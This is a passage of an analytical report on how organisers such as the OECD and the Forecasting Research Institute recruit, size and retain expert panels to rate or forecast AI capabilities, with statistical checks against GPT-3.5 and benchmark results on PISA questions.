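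The new experts' overall rating was more precise than the core experts', with a 95% confidence interval extending about 6 points either side rather than about 10. In arguing that the larger group added little, the OECD mentions that ratings were similarly spread in both groups. But a larger sample makes the average more precise without reducing the spread between experts. The confidence intervals don't show whether the extra precision was worth the cost.

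### What differed besides the number of experts

A larger group of the same kind of experts should give the same average, apart from chance. If the gap between the groups isn't due to chance, it must come from something other than size, such as who the experts were or how the OECD questioned them.

Seniority is one possible cause of the 8-point gap, since 15 of the 33 new experts were graduate students. If the other 18, who were experienced computer scientists, gave the same ratings as the core experts on average, the students must have rated AI about 18 points lower. If the students agreed with the core experts instead, the experienced computer scientists must have rated AI about 15 points lower. The OECD reports a single average for all 33, but it could calculate separate averages for the two subgroups from ratings it already has, which would help to distinguish these cases.

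The core experts were also better prepared. They had taken part in the earlier assessments with the adult skills test, and they received the science questions before the survey. The new experts received a description of the test and some example questions when they opened the survey, and had a month to finish. A core expert who remembered the dispute over numeracy would have known that the OECD wanted them to rate a single system built for the whole test. Some new experts may have rated the systems they used every day, which would have made them less confident.

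Discussion of the 20 questions probably wasn't the cause, because the core experts rated them before they met. According to Baret and colleagues, the OECD stopped inviting experts to redo the survey after nobody did so in 2021. Both groups' figures therefore appear to be averages of answers given separately, although the core experts had learned from one another in earlier rounds.

The groups may also have used different answer scales, which could have moved the averages. The OECD states in one passage that the larger sample could give any value from 0 to 100%, which implies that the core experts chose from the previous round's five fixed options. In another passage, it describes the whole science study as using a continuous scale. With only the five options, an expert who is 90% confident would have to round to 100%. Such rounding can change a rating by up to 12.5 points, slightly more than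 the largest gap in the table, though some of these changes would cancel out across many ratings.

### How many new experts came from one university

The 33 new experts may also have been less varied than you would expect from a group that size. The OECD's chapter on school tests lists 37 outside authors, and 12 of them worked at the Universitat Politècnica de València, though the list includes both core and new experts.

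Fifteen people rated AI on the adult skills test in 2021 and 2022, and at least ten of those Staneva credits in the OECD's account of that work are not among the 12 authors from Valencia. The core experts in the science round had all taken part in the adult skills assessments, so at most five of the 12 were core experts. If all 12 completed the science survey, at least seven were new experts, and the university supplied between 21 and 36% of the larger sample.

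One of the earlier raters, José Hernández-Orallo, works at the same university. This concentration is understandable, because the OECD recruited graduate students partly through its core experts. But it makes the additional ratings less valuable if people who work together make some of the same mistakes.

If errors had a correlation of 0.3 between any two colleagues from Valencia and were otherwise independent, the 33 experts would count as 15 independent ones with 12 such colleagues in the sample, and as 24 with seven. The core experts also shared contacts and earlier discussions, so they probably counted as fewer than 12 independent experts.

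### The check against GPT-3.5

In 2023 the OECD commissioned AI researchers to test two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on PISA questions. The expert survey had included 16 of the science questions, so the OECD could compare the experts' ratings with GPT-3.5's answers. GPT-3.5 solved 12 of the 16, including all of those at Levels 1 and 2. The results below count an average rating above 50% as a prediction that AI can solve the question.

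| Experts' average rating | GPT-3.5 solved it | GPT-3.5 failed |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 11 | 2 |
| Below 50% | 1 | 2 |

The experts' predictions matched GPT-3.5's results on 13 questions and differed on three. The ratings for those three were fairly close to 50%. The experts gave 47% to a question that GPT-3.5 solved, and 55% and 62% to two that it failed. The OECD concludes that experts, though often uncertain, can correctly assess the state of the art.

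However, someone who answered "solvable" every time would have been right on 12 of the 16 questions, one fewer than the experts. Even if the experts' ratings had no connection with GPT-3.5's results, the three questions they rated below 50% would include at least two of the model's four failures about 14% of the time. A fuller analysis could use the exact ratings to test whether the experts were more confident about the questions GPT-3.5 solved, but 16 questions would still be a small sample.

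The OECD also doesn't make clear whose ratings it used, referring only to "experts" in its text and chart title. It later cites the check as evidence that the larger group's ratings were valid, so it may have used the new experts' ratings or combined both groups. Scoring each group separately would have been more useful because it would have compared their accuracy directly.

GPT-3.5 solved every easy question that the researchers tested. The core experts had given easy questions an average rating of 78%, and the new experts 73%, so both groups were too cautious, the core experts slightly less so. The 5-point difference is too small, and the questions too few, to show that the core experts were better judges.

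GPT-3.5's failures on four questions are also weak evidence about the experts' accuracy, because the experts had rated a purpose-built system. The failures do not show that the ratings of 55% and 62% were wrong, or that the low ratings on the other two questions were right.

The 12 questions that GPT-3.5 solved are better evidence, and the experts gave 11 of them a rating above 50%. But a group that rated every question at 90% would have passed this test on all 12, so it can show that experts were too pessimistic but not that they were too optimistic. A correct answer is also not perfect proof of skill in science, because the OECD had published the questions years earlier and GPT-3.5 may have encountered them in its training data.

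### Direct tests on PISA since 2023

The OECD's researchers also tested the models on larger sets of questions. The OECD reports the results for reading and science in *Artificial intelligence and education and skills* and those for mathematics in *Putting AI to the test* (2023).

| Subject | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Compared with 15-year-old students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 73% | 85% | Both models did better |
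| Science | 66% | 84% | Both models did better |
| Mathematics | 35% | 40% | Students solved 51% |

GPT-3.5's 66% in science is lower than its 12 out of 16 (75%) in the comparison with experts, presumably because the researchers used a wider set of questions. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT made GPT-3.5 widely known, and scored 18 points higher in science, about twice the gap between the core and new experts. If ratings go out of date this quickly, an organiser may gain more by publishing sooner than by spending months recruiting more experts.

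AI's low scores in mathematics show that unclear instructions were not the only reason experts had difficulty with numeracy. AI at the time did well on text but poorly on quantitative problems. The OECD's chapter on education tests reports no direct check for the adult skills questions, although its experts disagreed most in their numeracy ratings.

*PISA-Bench* (Haller, Barth and colleagues, 2025) later tested 19 models on 122 questions from PISA tests of 2012 and earlier, all of which require an image to answer. The models answered the questions in English and five other languages. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, did best in English, with 71.0% correct and a standard error of about 4 points. The best freely downloadable model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, reached 69.4%. Models with fewer than 20 billion parameters averaged less than 55% across the languages.

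Haller and colleagues removed every text-only question, so GPT-4o's score of 71% does not mean that AI had become worse since GPT-4 scored 84% in science. They also had GPT-4o rephrase some questions and write missing answer options, which may have given it an advantage. A related model graded the answers.

Spatial and geometric questions were particularly hard, with error rates between 50 and 79% across languages. In one question, the test taker sees a stack of dice and has to work out what is visible from above. It resembles the adult skills question about packaged bottles, which the OECD's experts had rated the hardest for AI. Their judgement that AI would struggle with images was therefore still reasonable for the models tested. Those models all date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to the strongest systems of late 2026.

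Comparing these scores with students' results raises another problem, because 15-year-olds at school are a narrow group. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to replace them with the whole world's population. The team, which includes Hernández-Orallo, starts with questions from PISA and four other sources, together with the share of people who answered each one correctly. A language model receives these results and a description of the people tested, then estimates what share of everyone alive would succeed. The formula for a question's difficulty is:

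level = −log_B(share of the world's population who would solve it)

If the base B is 10, a question that one person in ten could solve is at level 1, and a question that one in a hundred could solve is at level 2. Romero and colleagues estimate a separate base for each capability so that the levels mean the same thing across capabilities. On the adjusted scales, current AI ranks higher relative to people in knowledge than in other capabilities.

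This method could make the phrase "better than students" more informative, but it does not provide a new PISA score for current models. The global figures also depend on the language model's estimates. Romero and colleagues tested the model's reasoning by having it predict a full sample's results from a subgroup's results. The best versions made only small errors, but no such check exists for the global figures, because nobody has given the test to everyone in the world.

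### The OECD's decision, and how to test size fairly

After the 2022 trial, the OECD decided to use small groups of experts it already knew for similar work in future. Cost was a major reason. Baret and colleagues expected to update the ratings every two to five years and doubted that the OECD could recruit a large sample each time. The project was also starting to use benchmark results, so it needed experts to choose and interpret evidence as well as rate test questions. A group that knows the project is well suited to this, regardless of how its average ratings compare with those of a larger sample.

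The decision was therefore reasonable, but the trial did not confirm the "robustness" of small groups, although the OECD claims it did. It compared one small panel with one larger sample, so it could not show how much results would vary between small panels. The OECD could have used the 33 new experts' ratings to help estimate this at no additional cost, by repeatedly drawing 12 of the experts at random and averaging their ratings. With an SD of 16 points, these averages would typically differ from the average of all 33 by 3.7 points. The real ratings would also show how often 12 people give a different answer from all 33 on a single question, where the spread is usually wider.

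This procedure isolates the effect of group size because every group comes from the same pool and answers the same survey on the same scale. A planned test could draw groups of 5, 12 and 33 from a larger pool, say 100 experts from many universities. The organiser should report students and experienced researchers separately, and could send the questions in advance to a random half of the pool to measure the effect of preparation.

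Testing the effect of discussion is harder because people in the same meeting influence one another, so each panel counts as a single observation. An organiser could randomly assign experts to panels of 12 and have half the panels discuss the questions before giving their ratings. Detecting a 5-point effect of discussion with 80% probability would then take about 14 panels of each kind, or 336 experts in total.

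If the same experts rated AI before and after the meeting, the study would need fewer people, because using each expert's first rating as a baseline removes much of the variation between individuals. Some panels should answer twice without a discussion, to show whether people change their ratings simply because they see the questions again. The organiser would probably have to make part of the honorarium conditional on completing the second survey, since none of the OECD's experts returned to their survey in 2021.

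None of these comparisons would show which group is more accurate. To test that, the experts would have to predict a named model's results on far more than 16 unpublished questions. If a group predicts correctly three times out of four, its score has a standard error of about 11 percentage points with 16 questions and about 4 with 100.

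## Keeping experts through long tasks and repeated rounds

Experts who agree to rate AI still have to finish the questionnaire, and return for later rounds if the organiser wants to track AI over time. The OECD had trouble with both. Other organisers have kept experts for longer by asking them to do less at a time.

### Long tasks and drop-out

In the 2016 pilot, 11 experts went through 113 questions from the adult skills test at a two-day meeting. Baret and colleagues think the project needed a long discussion at that stage because the experts first had to agree on what they were rating. But travel and accommodation made the meeting expensive, and the experts had little time to think alone.

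In 2021, the experts rated the 113 questions from home over two weeks, then met online for four hours. If each question took two minutes to rate, the ratings would take almost four hours and the whole exercise about a working day. The meeting was too short to cover the whole test, since 11 people would have had to share about two minutes per question.

The science survey had only 20 questions, but almost half of the people who had expressed interest did not finish it. Some who withdrew because they lacked time or weren't interested in the survey still wanted to meet the project team, so the task itself probably put off people who cared about the subject.

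Before rating anything, the new experts also had to read about the test, study examples and sketch an AI system. Longer instructions can prevent misunderstandings, but Baret and colleagues point out that experts will read only a limited amount before a long rating task. If a survey is too long, cutting questions is safer than cutting instructions, because a misunderstanding can affect every answer.

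### Why experts did not revise their ratings

The 11 experts in the 2021 round did not change their ratings after the meeting, so the published averages may include ratings they no longer agreed with. Baret and colleagues suggest that this was because the experts had already explained their new views in the discussion, and because going back through so many questions was impractical. The OECD used what experts said in meetings to supplement the percentages.

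Experts seem more willing to revise their answers when the organiser asks during the meeting. In the cybersecurity workshop on language models and malware, participants gave their second estimates straight after discussing each puzzle. The OECD could have used the last 20 minutes of its four-hour meeting for private second ratings of the ten most disputed questions. It would then have had ratings of these from before and after the discussion, without asking anyone to reopen the survey.

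### Giving each expert fewer questions

In an incomplete block design, each expert rates only some of the questions, and the organiser combines the parts. A short formula gives the number of experts:

experts = questions × ratings per question / questions per expert

If the OECD's 33 new experts had each rated five of the 20 science questions, each question would have received about eight ratings. To match the 12 ratings per question that the core experts gave, the OECD would have needed 20 × 12 / 5 = 48 experts. For the 113 adult skills questions, getting 12 ratings per question would take 91 experts if each rated 15 questions.

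Shortening the survey without recruiting more people therefore makes the average ratings less reliable. With a single-rater reliability of 0.2, the average of 33 ratings has a reliability of 0.89, while the average of eight has only 0.67. Baret and colleagues mention the design as a way to shorten their survey, but warn that estimating the missing ratings reliably takes a large sample.

The organiser also has to decide who rates which questions. It is better to vary the sets of five questions so that every pair of questions appears together about equally often. If the 20 questions were divided into four fixed sets and one set happened to go to pessimists, its questions would look harder than they are. Five questions form ten pairs, so 48 experts cover 480 pairs. The full test has 190 possible pairs, so each would appear two or three times.

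These overlaps make it possible to correct for optimists and pessimists. Suppose Expert A rates Question 1 at 80% and Question 2 at 60%, while Expert B rates Question 2 at 40% and Question 3 at 50%. Averaging the ratings for each question gives 80%, 50% and 50%. B rated the shared question 20 points lower than A did. Lowering A's ratings by 10 points and raising B's by 10 gives averages of 70%, 50% and 60%. Question 3 is then rated easier than Question 2, as it was by B. One shared question is too few for a reliable correction, because the 20-point gap may reflect a disagreement about that question alone. A real survey would estimate each expert's general tendency from many overlaps.

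Having 48 experts rate five questions each gives a more precise overall result than having 12 experts rate all 20, even though both groups produce 240 ratings. Suppose the experts' averages over the full test have an SD of 16 points, and each rating also varies by about 30 points for reasons specific to that expert and question. Averages over five questions would have a larger SD of about 20 points, but with four times as many experts, the standard error of the overall result would still fall from 4.6 to 2.9 points.

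Total spending on honoraria could in principle stay the same, since 48 payments of EUR 200 cost as much as 12 of EUR 800. The OECD did not test whether EUR 200 is enough to keep a professor. At its overall rate of 10.6%, finding 48 experienced experts would mean approaching about 450 people instead of 113, though fewer should drop out of a shorter survey.

### Questions that need several specialisms

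A long test is hard to divide between vision and language specialists because rating many of the questions takes both kinds of knowledge. For example, a science question may show a graph and ask which of two written claims it supports. A vision researcher may know that AI can read the graph but not whether it can follow the argument.

The organiser could have every expert rate whole questions and make sure each question gets ratings from both groups, such as six from vision researchers and six from language researchers. A large gap between the two averages would suggest that one group had missed something. Rating whole questions is simpler than asking each specialist about one part and combining the answers. If AI has a 90% chance of reading the graph and a 70% chance of judging the claims once it has read it, its chance of solving the question is 63%. But to give the 70% figure, the language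 specialist must estimate how well AI reasons about a graph it has read correctly, which again depends on both fields.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and has persuaded a few hundred experts to answer short surveys about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP as the first continuous survey of the same group of AI experts. The experts mostly make forecasts rather than rate current AI.

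The institute looked for prominent people whom policymakers might consult. It listed highly cited AI researchers, leading economists, people who had worked on major AI models, and staff of policy organisations. It also invited people from *TIME* magazine's lists of influential figures in AI. Participants could recommend colleagues, which led to 172 more invitations. A recommended person had to meet the criteria of another group or have over 1,000 academic citations (300 for doctoral students and postgraduate researchers).

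| Group | People on the institute's lists | Completed at least one survey | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| Total | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

People from industry were again the hardest to recruit. In all, 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys. Referrals and other sources presumably supplied those missing from the table. The institute also surveys 60 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public.

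Each LEAP survey has five or six questions and asks for written reasons. The median expert spent 44 minutes on it, excluding time away from the survey page. Twelve such surveys would take nearly nine hours, which may be about as long as the OECD's 2021 round took, but LEAP experts can spread those hours over a year.

Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of 12 surveys, or $166.67 for each one they complete. They can also win prizes for accurate forecasts and good explanations. At the median completion time, the basic payment works out to about $227 an hour.

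Even with this payment, the number of experts who completed the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, but by only 4% between the second and third. People who dislike the task may leave early, though two intervals are too few to establish a pattern. If completions kept falling by 4% per wave, the twelfth wave would have about half as many as the first.

The second wave ran from August to September 2025 and had 277 expert respondents, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). Before the third wave, completions fell by 1.7% among economists and 7.2% among policy experts. These drops amount to about one economist and seven policy experts, so they are not good evidence that economists are more likely to stay in the study.

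LEAP pays for each completed survey, so an expert who misses one month still has a reason to return the next. The Social Science Prediction Platform's *About the Forecasting Panel* says panelists receive $200 for six months but must complete at least 80% of the surveys, or roughly 15 to 25 projects. A threshold encourages regular participation, but someone who can no longer reach it has little financial reason to continue. An organiser could avoid this by paying for each survey and adding a bonus for completing most of them.

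A large repeated panel is expensive. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recommended $1,071,000 over two years to create a panel of AI forecasters at the institute. Paying 277 experts in full for two years would cost $1,108,000, which is more than the grant, without counting staff, prizes or other participants. Missed surveys reduce that cost, and LEAP has another funder.

### Short statements instead of test questions

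The University of Chicago's Clark Center runs a panel of economists who say whether they agree with short statements about economics and policy. LEAP recruited some of its economists from this panel, and the OECD chose the panel as the model for its planned survey of AI experts.

A statement for AI experts might read, "Current AI systems can recognise sarcasm in a conversation as reliably as most adults." Experts could answer in a minute or two, without imagining a development team or working through a test. The organiser could repeat the statement later to see whether agreement had grown.

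But agreement is a less precise measure than a rating. If support for the statement rises from 60 to 75%, AI has not necessarily become 15 points better at recognising sarcasm, because some experts may have changed their minds after a small improvement or only just heard of an older result. Once nearly everyone agrees, the statement can no longer be used to measure progress, and the organiser needs a harder one.

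People can also interpret words such as "reliably" differently. LEAP gives its experts detailed definitions and background figures for each question, but still had to drop a question about AI in school lessons because too many participants misread it. A short statement has less room for such definitions.

### When turnover looks like a change in AI

When experts leave a panel and others replace them, the average rating can change even if AI does not. Suppose 50 members of a 100-person panel follow the newest systems closely and rate AI at 70% on a test, while the other 50 rate it at 50%. The average is 60%. Over the next year, 30 of the close followers leave for jobs at AI companies, and the organiser replaces them with people who rate AI at 50%. The average falls to 54%, although nobody has changed their mind and AI is no worse.

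The following formula separates the two causes:

change in average = share who stayed × change in their ratings + share replaced × (newcomers' average now − leavers' average before)

In this example, the change is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × (50 − 70), or −6 points. If AI had improved enough to raise everyone's rating by 5 points, the published average would still fall from 60% to 59%. Comparing only the ratings of the 70 people who answered both times would show the 5-point increase.

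Replacing a few experts can shift the average rating of a small panel more than that of a large sample. If the five newcomers to the OECD's 11-member panel in 2021 had rated AI 20 points lower than the five people they replaced, that change alone would have lowered the panel's average by about 9 points.

LEAP has begun to compare the same people's answers over time. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts answered a first-wave question about AI's effect on society by 2040 for a second time. Among those who answered both times, support for a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity or cars, as the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. Turnover cannot explain this increase, but the increase may not represent the whole panel, because people who stay may change their views differently from those who leave.

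Weighting can correct for some differences between waves. Employees of the leading AI laboratories were 18% of the people LEAP invited but only 8% of its first-wave respondents. Murphy and colleagues raised their share to 16% by giving them more weight. Using the same target shares in every wave would limit how much the average moves when the number of laboratory employees changes. But weighting cannot correct for a characteristic the organiser never recorded, such as how closely someone follows new systems.

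Turnover also directly affects some LEAP forecasts. The institute has asked what share of the panel will agree in 2030 that current AI systems have particular cognitive limitations, and the correct answer will depend partly on who is still on the panel then.

A long-running panel needs new members, since someone who knew AI well in 2025 may have moved to another subject by 2030. An organiser could replace a quarter of the panel each year and have the newcomers and leavers both answer the same round. The difference between their answers would show how much of the later change in the panel's ratings came from replacing members.

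### The OECD's work with experts since 2023

In 2023, the OECD decided to work with small groups of experts. It then replaced most ratings of test questions with direct measures of AI, such as benchmarks and competitions, which experts help select and interpret.

The main result is a set of AI Capability Indicators, which the OECD published in a trial version in June 2025. They cover nine abilities, including language, vision and creativity, on scales from 1 to 5. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, and Level 5 means that AI matches every aspect of the human ability. The OECD placed AI at Level 2 or 3 across the scales, but it settled those ratings in November 2024, so they do not describe the systems of late 2026.

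Thirty-two experts wrote the chapters of the technical report, and another 25 reviewed them. Some reviewers checked the whole framework, while others assessed only the scales in their own field. Dividing the work by field works better here than it did for the school questions, because each scale covers one kind of ability. A vision researcher can review the vision scale without rating questions that mix several abilities.

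Some experts stayed with the project as their role changed. José Hernández-Orallo, for example, had rated AI on the adult skills test, and Staneva and the rest of the project team list him among the indicators' developers.

The OECD also announced a return to larger surveys. It planned to recruit an expert panel during 2025 and survey it monthly from 2026 about statements on AI's capabilities. The survey would focus on abilities that public benchmarks do not cover and give early signs of research on problems that had been too hard. By early October 2026, the OECD did not appear to have announced the panel's launch, size or pay.

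The OECD's public requests to experts in 2026 are more modest. Its *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, posted on a European Commission website, lists two priorities for the year: updating the indicators from public evidence and linking them to tasks at work. The OECD is seeking benchmarks, evaluations and reports, contacts with related projects, and partners for pilots. The call does not mention the monthly panel or request AI ratings.

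The project has made visible progress on the second priority. In April 2026, it scheduled a session, announced as the OECD's *AI's Implications for work* (2026), to present a database about AI's implications for occupations. An OECD paper (2026) also maps the indicators to occupations. The monthly survey may still be in preparation, but an organiser cannot yet cite it as evidence that AI experts will answer an intergovernmental body every month.

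### Combining a small panel with a larger sample

A small panel can prepare the questions for a larger survey. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI systems, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot with eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. They asked participants how AI might speed up its own development, partly to find out where the experts disagreed most. An organiser could do the same to decide which questions are worth the expense of a larger sample.

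A panel of eight could first agree on which AI system to imagine, then test the instructions and rate all 20 science questions. If its members broadly agreed on 14 questions and disagreed on the other six, the organiser could send those six to 60 other experts. If the ratings for a question had a standard deviation of 35 points, the standard error of the mean would fall from about 12 points with the panel to 4.5 with the larger sample. At LEAP's rate of about $167 per survey, the 60 experts would cost roughly $10,000.

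The organiser should not present the result for the six disputed questions as the result for the whole test. If the panel rates the 14 agreed questions at 90% and the sample rates the other six at 50%, the average across all 20 questions is 78%. The organiser should also send a few of the agreed questions to the larger sample, in case the eight panel members share a mistake.

A large sample can also rate the questions first, and a small panel can then discuss the ones where ratings varied most, using the raters' written reasons to look for misunderstandings. This gives the panel less influence over the survey, but if the panel finds that the instructions were ambiguous, the organiser has to pay for some of the ratings twice.

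A small panel could update the ratings every year, and a larger sample could answer a short selection of the same questions every third year. The organiser could also recruit replacements for the panel from the larger sample. These people would already have rated AI on some of the questions, so the organiser could compare their ratings with a departing member's before choosing one of them.
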